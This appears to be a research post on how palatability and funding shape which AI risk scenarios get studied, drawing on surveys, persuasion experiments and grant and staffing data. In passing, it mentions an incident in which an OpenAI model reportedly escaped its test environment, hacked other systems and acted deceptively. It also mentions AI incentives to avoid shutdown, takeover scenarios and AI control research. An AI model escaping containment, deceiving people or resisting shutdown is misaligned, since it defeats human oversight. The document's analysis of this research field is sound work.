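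About 24% of respondents changed more than their vocabulary. Of these, some (7% of respondents) made their studies less sensitive, for instance by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority sexual preferences. The other 17% dropped studies or did not renew them. Four people changed jobs, and one of them left academic research. About a tenth felt only pride at having made the list, though Kempner found that even researchers who said the affair had strengthened their commitment censored themselves.

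These figures are self-reports from two or three years after the event, with no comparison group, and researchers shaken by the row may have been more likely to reply. But even if none of the 80 people who didn't reply changed anything, about 9% of all the targeted researchers would still have dropped a study and 26% would have changed their wording, which is a substantial effect for a threat that never led to anyone losing a grant.

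Researchers can also avoid a topic while disapproving of taboos. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) reports interviews with 41 academics from many disciplines about which questions researchers avoid. Of the 41, 37 disagreed that an editor should reject a paper because its results clash with society's norms. Researchers can also censor themselves without politicians being involved. In a later survey, *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, more conservative professors reported more self-censorship on every contested conclusion it covered, with correlations between conservatism and self-censorship of 0.20 to 0.35.

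Rewording was about twice as common as any change to the research itself, so a shift in how AI researchers describe their work is poor evidence that the work has changed. Rewording also makes the work harder to count, a problem some of Kempner's respondents complained about in the NIH's own grant database. The sex researchers, however, had seen their names on a list in Congress, and most felt that only federal grants could support projects on the scale they wanted. Someone who studies suffering risks has probably never been on such a list and can apply to private donors. But those donors are few, and a researcher who offends one of them may have no other source of funding.

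### The price of moving a scientist

If researchers drift away from an awkward subject, a funder could try to pay them to return. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much that costs. Most NIH money goes to projects that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also requests research on particular topics, typically setting aside $2–3 million for each request. Scientists can apply with little trouble if they already work on something close to the topic; otherwise they have to change what they study.

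The data cover about 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call. Myers measured how similar each scientist's earlier publications were to the text of the call, using an algorithm that gives a high score to two documents when both make frequent use of the same rare topics. In a typical pair the chance of an application was tiny, about 1 in 1,800. The model for that chance is

P(apply) = α + σS + φM + δN

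where S is similarity, M is the money on offer and N is the number of rivals the scientist expects. N has to be in the equation because a large pot attracts more competitors, which hides some of its appeal. Nobody can observe expectations, so Myers first predicted every scientist's chance of applying from the other variables, and then added up the predictions for each call.

The coefficients σ and φ determine how much extra money it takes to get a scientist to change direction. If a call is less similar to a scientist's past work by ΔS, the money must rise by ΔM = (σ/φ)ΔS to keep the chance of applying the same. Scientists needed about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their earlier work. That is a short distance, roughly the step from a dengue vaccine to a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV for a virologist who has just tested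 a Zika vaccine in monkeys. In the 2024 slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more money changes direction by about 1%.

How long the change lasts is less clear. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, an account for general readers, Myers reported that winners of these grants shifted towards the requested topic but that the effect faded after four or five years. In the 2024 slides, the answer to whether redirections persist is simply "yes".

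The price may be high because scientists lack the right equipment, a single piece of which often costs over $100,000, or years of specialised knowledge. Distaste may also contribute, since NIH staff told Myers that they use the calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, which are presumably subjects that scientists already preferred to avoid. The estimate therefore combines the cost of equipment and retraining with distaste, and a donor can't tell from it how much of the price is due to distaste.

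Paying AI researchers to change topics should cost less than it does in virology, because someone who moves from testing models for bioweapons knowledge to testing them for hidden loyalties needs no new laboratory. The field is also young, so a donor can pay people to enter it instead of paying them to switch. But if the first donors and employers hired people to study takeover because they found that scenario easiest to accept, those people are probably still studying it, and a later donor who prefers to fund work on lock-in may have to pay a good deal to move them.

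### Nanotechnology without self-copying machines

In nanotechnology, the nearest parallel to AI, the worrying scenario came before the respectable field. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He warned that runaway copies might consume the living world, which became known as the "grey goo" scenario. Much of the public understood nanotechnology in these terms.

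In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal programme whose budget soon reached hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Its planners defined nanotechnology by size, as work on structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. This definition covered much existing chemistry, materials science and electronics, and it did not depend on assemblers. Three months later the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that self-replicating machines were so dangerous that scientists should give up research that might lead to them. People seeking money from Congress now had a strong reason to distance themselves from Drexler.

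Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and a leading advocate of the programme, gave a scientific reason in *Scientific American* in 2001, arguing that assemblers were impossible. He said that a machine controlling every atom in a reaction would need more "fingers" than could fit into so small a space, and that atoms would stick to the fingers and could not be released. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build other molecules. In their last exchange, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need water and can make only a limited range of materials, then accused Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children".

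President Bush signed a law on nanotechnology research the same week. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's project, was feasible, but the final law called for a study of molecular self-assembly, which chemists already used every day. It mentioned self-replicating machines only in a clause on responsible development, as one of several subjects for the National Research Council to review. The council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing systems might achieve, and it recommended experiments to find out. This was a much weaker conclusion than Smalley's claim that such manufacturing was impossible, but the research programme had already taken shape by then.

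The programme's money went to carbon nanotubes, smaller electronic components, drug delivery and new coatings. Researchers studying nanotechnology's dangers mostly asked whether tiny particles leak into rivers or harm people who inhale them. This was sensible, since such particles were already in products. It also suited the programme better than studying grey goo, because toxicologists can test the particles and regulators can limit exposure to them.

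Palatability may not have caused this. Smalley may have been sincere, and many chemists agreed with him, so the programme may have left out assemblers because its scientists thought they wouldn't work. But neither his complaint about frightened children nor the change of wording in the bill has any bearing on whether atoms would stick to an assembler's fingers. Drexler also changed his position, arguing with Chris Phoenix in 2004 that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, so the danger he had made famous was easy to avoid.

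The same could happen to AI safety. A funder can keep a field's name, define it around problems that existing departments know how to study, and leave out the scenario that first made people worry. Scientists don't have to refute that scenario, although it is easier to leave out if someone eminent has called it impossible. Assemblers needed a long, expensive research programme that nobody else was paying for, so the government delayed the danger along with the benefits when it declined to support Drexler's machines. But AI companies will keep building more capable systems whether or not anyone funds research on what those systems might do.

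## Experiments and surveys on which AI risk arguments persuade

An advocate who replaces a strange scenario with a milder one is guessing how the audience will react. Since 2022, several researchers have tested such guesses by showing people different arguments about AI risk and recording their reactions. Others have asked experts which scenarios they consider likely or severe, so readers can compare the arguments that persuade people with the dangers that experts take most seriously.

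### What machine learning researchers liked to read

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a pilot study with about 28 authors of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences. They gave each author the same eight essays and talks introducing AI safety, which they expected to take three and a half hours in total. The authors rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

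The researchers liked "More Is Different for AI", a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, best. Gates's talk about how AI researchers see the future and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman came next. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard did badly, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, although Gates and Burns thought both were excellent. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and for texts by AI researchers, and complained about philosophical arguments and appeals to fear.

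Cotra and Carlsmith were arguably the most direct about existential risk, so the readers may have disliked the claim itself rather than its presentation. Steinhardt barely mentioned alignment and said nothing explicit about existential risk. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read his posts and carry on as before. Another worried that gentler introductions might persuade more people but lead them to work on topics that matter less for existential safety. A third suggested more hopefully that researchers who start thinking about a related topic may be more receptive to the main argument a year later, or even arrive at it themselves.

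Gates's talk doesn't fit this pattern, because it was about alignment and existential risk throughout and still came near the top. Perhaps researchers will listen to a frightening subject if the speaker presents data about people like them. But the participants also knew that Gates was running the study, and some may have favored the talk out of politeness.

Another problem is that everyone did the readings in the same order, starting with Bowman and Stuart Russell, then Steinhardt, Carlsmith, Cotra, Paul Christiano, Gates and John Schulman. Carlsmith therefore always followed the eventual favourite, and nobody knows how he would have rated if read first. The readers could also see who wrote each one. One commenter wanted to repeat the study with the names swapped, suspecting that researchers call an argument "speculative" when it comes from someone they don't respect. None of the three ratings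 measured whether a reading had changed anyone's mind.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked respondents for their beliefs before and after a reading. The survey had 111 respondents, mostly academics, and about 10% of the people Field emailed replied. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts: a piece by Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's *Wired* essay on self-replicating machines, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Russell's text got the best reception, but none of the four had a statistically significant effect on beliefs. Only 87 people, roughly 22 per text, reached the final part of the survey, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

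Field also found that many experts didn't know the arguments they were rejecting. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. People who knew less about it were more inclined to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. But the correlation is only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation may also run the other way, since researchers who dismiss catastrophic risks have little reason to learn about the concept.

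Concern for digital minds was more common than one might expect, with 57% agreeing that AI systems, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about and 21% disagreeing. Field describes this belief as shared by groups that usually disagree, but average agreement was 4.3 out of 5 among safety researchers and 3.3 among academics. Agreeing in an anonymous questionnaire that something "may" be true also carries no risk, unlike writing it in a grant application.

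### Which scenarios experts think likely

An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the vivid stories in books about advanced AI make the subject very easy to discuss, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) collected the most useful figures on where that risk might lie in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at the main AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios was responsible.

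In the first scenario, made famous by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to take over the world. Two others come from an essay by Christiano. In one, many AI systems learn to seek influence and eventually fail catastrophically; in the other, they pursue goals that are easy to measure until humans have lost part of their influence over the future. The last two are war and misuse. The median estimates for all five were between 10% and 12.5%, compared with 20% for "other scenarios".

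Clarke and colleagues point out that researchers had nevertheless examined the superintelligence scenario far more closely than the rest. If the experts were right, something other than likelihood explains why it got more attention. The scenario resembles a film plot, so its age is a simpler explanation than its palatability. Most of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Most respondents (69%) also said they now thought the superintelligence scenario less likely than when they joined the field.

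Respondents disagreed widely despite the similar medians. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and the typical respondent's confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The scenarios also overlapped, and Clarke and colleagues recommend treating the results only as a rough guide.

Machine learning researchers outside these organisations worry about a different mix of dangers. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and more than half thought that scenarios including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality warranted substantial or extreme concern. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions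 about extinction specified no mechanism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that somebody ought to find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That seems reasonable, but we can't learn from the extinction answers which threats respondents had in mind, since someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may be thinking of takeover, a pandemic or nothing in particular.

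For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 specific risks over three rounds. The experts could read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their ratings. They estimated how bad each risk would be by 2030 if governments and companies took no further precautions. Dangerous AI capabilities, competitive races, and weapons and cyberattacks tied at 3.49 out of 5, followed by power centralization at 3.47 and false information at 3.44.

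These gaps are tiny, and a different measure changes the order. The experts gave false information about a 13% chance of causing a catastrophe (such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses). They gave misalignment about 17%, though it did not make the top five for average severity. The experts' worries also didn't always match their ratings. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all of them chose the three risks that concerned them most, but those who had rated its severity placed it 20th.

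Suffering risks and value lock-in hardly appear in any of these surveys.

| Survey | Suffering risks | Value lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Not among the five scenarios | Not a separate scenario |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Not among the scenarios | Authoritarian control, which need not be permanent |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Welfare of AI systems, left out of the main charts | Power centralization; lock-in only as an example of catastrophic harm |

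A subject can disappear from a survey's main results without anyone objecting to it, as AI welfare did. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about it, but their severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, none of which an AI system could suffer. They told the experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. The experts struggled, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a judgment of its importance. The researchers therefore put the results in the supplementary material instead of the main charts. This was an honest way to handle bad data, but an official who looks only at the charts will not learn that the experts were asked about AI welfare.

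The scale listed "authoritarian lock-in" as an example of catastrophic harm, at the same level as a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues concede that it might belong nearer to 100 million. Someone who worries about lock-in because it could last for millions of years would think even the higher figure far too low. The five-year horizon also leaves out most of the harm, which would come later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, includes a related question about whether any of the ten largest economies will slide into authoritarianism, but that isn't the same as lock-in, because countries have recovered from authoritarianism before.

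In February 2026, organisers surveyed people attending an invitation-only summit on existential risk. Of the 59 who agreed to share their answers, 43 wanted more resources for scenarios in which people use AI to seize power. On average, the 59 slightly favoured fewer resources for takeover by misaligned AI. One respondent wanted more work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might understand it better. Before the event, the organisers had recommended memos in favour of prioritising human takeover, and one critical commenter thought the poll mostly amplified views that were already common in that circle.

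### What moves the public

Opposition to talk of extinction is less widespread than is often assumed. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of the US public agreed and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, mentioned by 36% of opponents, was that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. This is roughly what Hilgartner and Bosk's model, in which problems compete for limited public attention, would predict.

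*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also asked people for a ranking. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and older people. Existential risk came last overall and only fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds, who found it more compelling than most people did.

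Three messages are a small sample for judging a theme. One of the mental health messages, about a good AI therapist who made a user doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled the whole theme below average. Without it, the theme scored about zero. A forced choice also can't show whether people rejected the losing message or just liked the other one more, and participants didn't have to sign a petition or write to a politician. In focus groups, people who worried a lot about jobs rarely connected that worry with politics and tended to think retraining was their own responsibility.

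Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the failure of existential risk arguments to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the lack of any link to their own lives. They acknowledge that they took these explanations from other fields and did not test them on AI. One of their examples of a message likely to put people off is "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

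Soares gave a talk on that book at Harvard in March 2026, followed by a conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers from 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

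This does little to refute the message test, because the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title and the speaker helped measure the event's success. But it does suggest that a blunt argument can persuade newcomers who are willing to listen for an hour. Someone who wants a machine learning researcher to change subject usually offers an hour of argument rather than a campaign poster.

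An actual incident may persuade people more than warnings from AI company leaders. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions to a script as they listened. The first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced them with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Both groups then found catastrophe plausible, and many participants were horrified.

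They also began to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The resemblance to science fiction apparently did no harm once there was a real case as well, although the second script itself mentioned Hollywood, which may have weakened the objection. Engagious also changed other passages, such as replacing the complaint that AI makes people dumber with one that it dehumanises them. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to the incident alone, and focus groups are a poor basis for estimating its size. But if the incident caused most of the improvement, new evidence achieved something that softer wording might not have. Such evidence would also help some threat models much more than others, because a model can break out of a test environment in an afternoon, but permanent lock-in can't be demonstrated in a short time.

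None of these public tests included a message about suffering risks or about values becoming permanently fixed. The closest was a line in the Engagious script about people using AI to gain control over others. The belief that the public would recoil from messages about astronomical suffering may well be right, but these studies provide no direct evidence for it.

### Whether one fear crowds out another

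Critics often argue that talk of extinction from AI distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none.

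The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which respondents considered more likely throughout. The second experiment gave the critics some support, since people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction.

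Most people can therefore worry about two risks at once, at least on a questionnaire that lets them rate both highly. Foundations have limited budgets, so funding one risk leaves less money for others. The forced choices in the jobs-and-children test are closer to a funder's position, and existential risk lost in that test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction in reviewing the headline experiments. It says the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise. The results also leave open the opposite complaint, that popular worries about jobs or weapons draw resources away from suffering risks.

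### From a changed mind to a changed subject

Gates came closest to measuring whether persuasion affects research. In February and March 2022, before the reading study, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. The interviews covered the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. The researchers were divided on both. Five or six months later, 51% of them said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

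This result is impressive for a single conversation, but it is self-reported and has no comparison group. It also predates ChatGPT's release, so the audience has changed a good deal since. "Something new" could mean anything from reading a paper to starting a project.

The interviews are more informative about what kept researchers from working on alignment. Of 55 who discussed whether they might work on it, 13 were potentially interested, and Gates tended not to ask the most sceptical, so the true share was probably lower. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need incentives or a more specific question, of the kind that the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was meant to supply. Those who weren't interested mostly had other priorities and skills, and some wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. These answers fit Fujimura's account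 of do-able problems better than they fit palatability, because a researcher can fully accept an argument and still lack a specific problem to work on.

A better experiment would give different threat models to randomly chosen researchers and follow their papers, grant applications and jobs for several years. It would need many more than 97 people, because few scientists change subject in any given year, and it should include suffering risks and lock-in. None of these studies did this, so their ratings and opinions cannot show whether a more acceptable argument leads to different research. The number of people working on each problem is separate evidence.

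## Grants, jobs and papers by research direction

If palatability affects which AI risks people study, there should be some sign of it in grants, jobs and papers. The broadest public dataset on the field covers 2005 to June 2026. Its compiler sorted 323 events, such as the founding of an organisation, a well-known paper or a grant, into 18 research directions. The events include 79 itemised grants totalling $763.6 million. The compiler also counted papers by subject on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals publish them.

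Most of the directions are methods, such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside an AI model) and evaluations (testing what a model can do or is inclined to do). A single method can serve several threat models. For example, one evaluation may test whether a model would help a terrorist, and another whether it would deceive its owner. The dataset is therefore much better evidence of how researchers work than of which catastrophe they are trying to prevent.

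### A shrinking share for philosophy

In 2005–2013, 67% of the recorded events concerned "foundations and strategy", which covers forecasting, broad reasoning about humanity's long-term prospects and the mathematical theory of idealised agents. By 2024–2026 that share had fallen to 6%, and technical safety had about 60%. This shift does not by itself show that the field dropped its strangest concerns as it became respectable.

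Work on foundations accounted for six of the nine events in the first period (67%) and about five of the 82 non-grant events in the last (6%). The number of events hardly fell, and the share dropped because other work grew. The compiler also searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones, so the counts partly reflect search effort.

Some of the decline was real. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded, closed in April 2024, and MIRI gave up technical research for communications and policy that year. The compiler thinks donors lost interest in theory unconnected to deep learning once large language models mattered most. This interpretation is plausible, but it has more to do with Fujimura's do-able problems than with palatability, since researchers could now experiment on real models.

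### Where the grants went

The compiler was able to assign $680.0 million of the grants to a direction.

| Direction | Itemised grants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Field-building (training, fellowships and other infrastructure) | $326.1 million | 48% |
| Evaluations | $96.7 million | 14% |
| Interpretability | $1.04 million | 0.15% |
| All other directions | $256.2 million | 38% |

Evaluations had no itemised grants before 2024, so their rise looks very sudden. But $56 million of the evaluations total comes from the four- or five-year budgets that Canada and Australia announced for their AI safety institutes, which presumably do other things too. The compiler filed a similar British programme, the £100 million taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, under field-building. Moving its roughly $125 million to evaluations would raise their share from 14% to 33% and cut field-building to 30%,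 with no change in actual spending.

Grants for governance, meaning work on policy and institutions, grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's history of donors' work on extreme AI risks, connects this growth with the public attention that followed ChatGPT. The yearly figures only partly support this, because more than half of the increase came before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. Governance grants had already reached $10.3 million that year.

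The comparison of 2018 with 2023 also leaves out 2019, when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. That grant was three times the whole 2023 figure. The field's main donor clearly found policy research acceptable well before most voters had heard of chatbots.

### Research that grants did not pay for

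Interpretability received 0.15% of the grant money classified by research direction, but the number of papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Researchers wrote about 37 times as many interpretability papers as its grants would predict at the field's average number of papers per grant dollar. The compiler's count of all AI safety papers, which includes each paper only once, grew slightly faster over the same four years, from 351 to 3,813.

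This is largely because companies pay for this work. Anthropic has published a long series of interpretability studies, and Google DeepMind released a free set of tools called Gemma Scope. The start-up Goodfire raised $50 million from investors to work on interpretability, about 48 times the total of all the itemised grants.

A 2023 estimate of the field's funding put Anthropic's full cost per safety employee at about $600,000 a year. A 2025 headcount lists 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability, who would cost roughly $24 million a year at that rate. Many of them probably work on something else, but even if only half studied interpretability, Anthropic would spend more than ten times as much on it in a year as the dataset records in grants for all years together.

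The grant figure for interpretability is also too low. Another $83.6 million isn't assigned to a research direction, mostly because the donor reported it only as general technical safety, and some of it surely paid for interpretability. Part of the field-building money did too, since a fellowship that trains an interpretability researcher counts as training rather than interpretability.

Reward modelling is a more extreme case. It developed into reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a company trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Safety researchers helped invent the technique, which then became a standard way to make commercial chatbots useful. The number of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and the dataset contains no itemised grants for it.

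Philanthropic grants evidently do not determine how much researchers publish on each subject. Money could still steer research, though, because companies fund it too. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) introduces an interview with Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited a journal issue on AI and power. They argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. Burrell and Metcalf are mainly concerned with limits on criticism of the industry. The growth of reward modelling suggests that companies can also steer research in a less sinister way, when the people they hire to make models work better write papers about that work.

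Donors' tastes probably matter much more for research on value lock-in or suffering in the far future than for interpretability. No company sells a product that needs a theory of either subject, so if donors decline, hardly anyone else has a reason to pay for the work.

AI control means getting useful work from an AI system safely even if it is trying to subvert its users. Redwood Research, the main group behind it, received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, and set out its control agenda later, by 2023. This also complicates the idea that donors choose a subject and researchers follow, because the donor funded the group before the group chose the subject. If palatability affected these grants, it did so through the donor's choice of whom to trust.

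### Who pays

For years the field depended heavily on one donor. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. But $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI. Without that grant, spending would have doubled that year instead of growing more than sixfold. Annual spending peaked at $81.7 million in 2021.

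Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million by 2023, and they consider the influence of this money hard to overstate. They also describe a dispute over its grant to OpenAI. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI speed up dangerous progress. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say over safety there. Any claim that a grant created a line of research is uncertain for a similar reason, since someone else might have funded the work.

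Grants also vary widely in size. Up to 2023, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was $265,000, but the average was $1.7 million. A few large grants therefore make up most of the total, and the breakdown of spending by subject may mostly reflect a few people's opinions of a few organisations.

Governments began funding this research in 2023. Of the itemised grants, $415 million (54%) came from philanthropists, $339 million (44%) from governments and $9 million from a fund that AI companies support jointly. The largest government sums are about $159 million for the British institute and its programmes and $74 million from ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research. The government share is probably too high, because the compiler recorded announced budgets in full but missed much private giving. The dataset itemises $176.8 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, whose own annual totals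 add up to $304.5 million. It includes $9 million from Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, which had directed $89 million by the end of 2025. With the higher figures for both, the government share would be about 35%, although this may count some of Longview's money twice.

Government funding reduces the influence of any one donor's preferences, but ministries have their own reasons to avoid embarrassment. Most government funding has so far gone to field-building, evaluations and robustness (making models harder to fool or break). Officials can support all three without taking a position on what AI might do in the far future.

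The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), funded mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, is the second-largest philanthropic source in the dataset. One analysis sorted the 89 organisations SFF supported in its 2025 round according to the work described on their websites.

| Cause | Best estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | 7% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.2 million | Under 1% |
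| Various | $2.1 million | 6% |

The AI figure would be between $28.2 million and $30.6 million however one divided the organisations that work on several causes. In earlier years SFF gave relatively more to reducing the risk of nuclear war and to general resilience. The concentration on AI fits a donor who thinks AI has become more dangerous. It also fits applicants' incentives, because many organisations that SFF had already supported for other work moved into AI during the previous year or two. But "AI" is a single category here, so the split doesn't show whether Tallinn's money favours one AI threat model over another. His published priorities include off-switches, limits on computing and committees that could veto AI projects, which suggest he mostly fears loss of control.

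Researchers with unusual ideas have often turned to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose median grant was only $23,000. The fund was never fully independent of the largest donor, Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40% of its money in 2022. It has published no account of its grants since early 2024 and was looking for new leaders in April 2026.

Giving in 2026 will be far higher than in 2025, and the dataset contains none of it.

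| Funder | Giving in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | More than double its 2025 AI safety giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $177 million directed by June, against just over $60 million in all of 2025 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Up to $100 million across its causes, more than triple its 2025 giving |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million planned |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion planned across all causes |

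These sums overlap in places, so they cannot be added together. In six months, Longview directed an amount equal to almost a quarter of all the grants in the dataset. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big donors have been funding AI safety for years. So far, few large donors have been won over by the public's new interest in AI, so most of the money still passes through people who formed their views before the subject was popular.

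Macroscopic and Longview are also less wary of unusual subjects than one might expect. Macroscopic lists the welfare of AI systems among its priorities, and Longview runs a Digital Minds Fund. The number of people working on digital sentience reportedly rose after Longview's recent grants. If so, funding can draw researchers to an unpalatable topic quite quickly once a donor is willing to be associated with it.

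### No category for suffering or lock-in

The dataset has no research direction for suffering risk or value lock-in. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) appears under its earlier name as one of several institutes working on broad strategy. Formation Research, which studies lock-in and is run by two people, appears among recently founded organisations. The compiler names Macroscopic, one of CLR's main funders, as a source of grants but includes no money from it in the itemised total.

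The dataset has no category for suffering risks, so a search for spending on them finds nothing, which readers could easily mistake for no spending at all. The true amount is small but above zero. Without a category, readers can't tell whether it is rising or compare papers with grants, as they can for interpretability. Lock-in research has no category either, so the charts would look the same if donors had doubled their support for it last year.

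Missing categories can also hide researchers whose work is listed under another heading. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) catalogues research agendas and estimates how many people work on each. It lists CLR among the groups that study "character training" (shaping the personality a language model displays) and Macroscopic as a funder of research on how several AI systems could cooperate. Both organisations may well be trying to reduce suffering risks through this work, but someone counting agendas by name would miss that.

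The catalogue has a related bias. Arb Research, which made it with funding from Coefficient Giving, tried to include early and obscure work but concedes that its compilers "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which somebody can already write a paper. This bias, which one would expect from Wei Dai's argument about legibility, means that counts of papers and agendas will understate the subjects that are hardest to present, even if the people counting have nothing against them.

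### The jobs

The most complete headcount, from September 2025, found about 620 people in technical AI safety and 489 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. In 2022 the same analyst had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. Technical staff roughly doubled in three years while non-technical staff grew almost fivefold, which is consistent with the rise in governance grants.

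Adding up the technical organisations by their main subject gives the following figures.

| Main subject | Staff | Share of technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 16% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Lock-in | 2 | 0.3% |

More than half of the interpretability staff work at Anthropic or Goodfire, which again suggests that companies have filled the gap left by grants. No technical organisation works mainly on suffering risk. On the non-technical list, CLR has five people and Forethought, which studies AI-enabled coups among other things, has eight. Together with the two at Formation Research, they account for 15 of about 1,100 people, or 1.4%.

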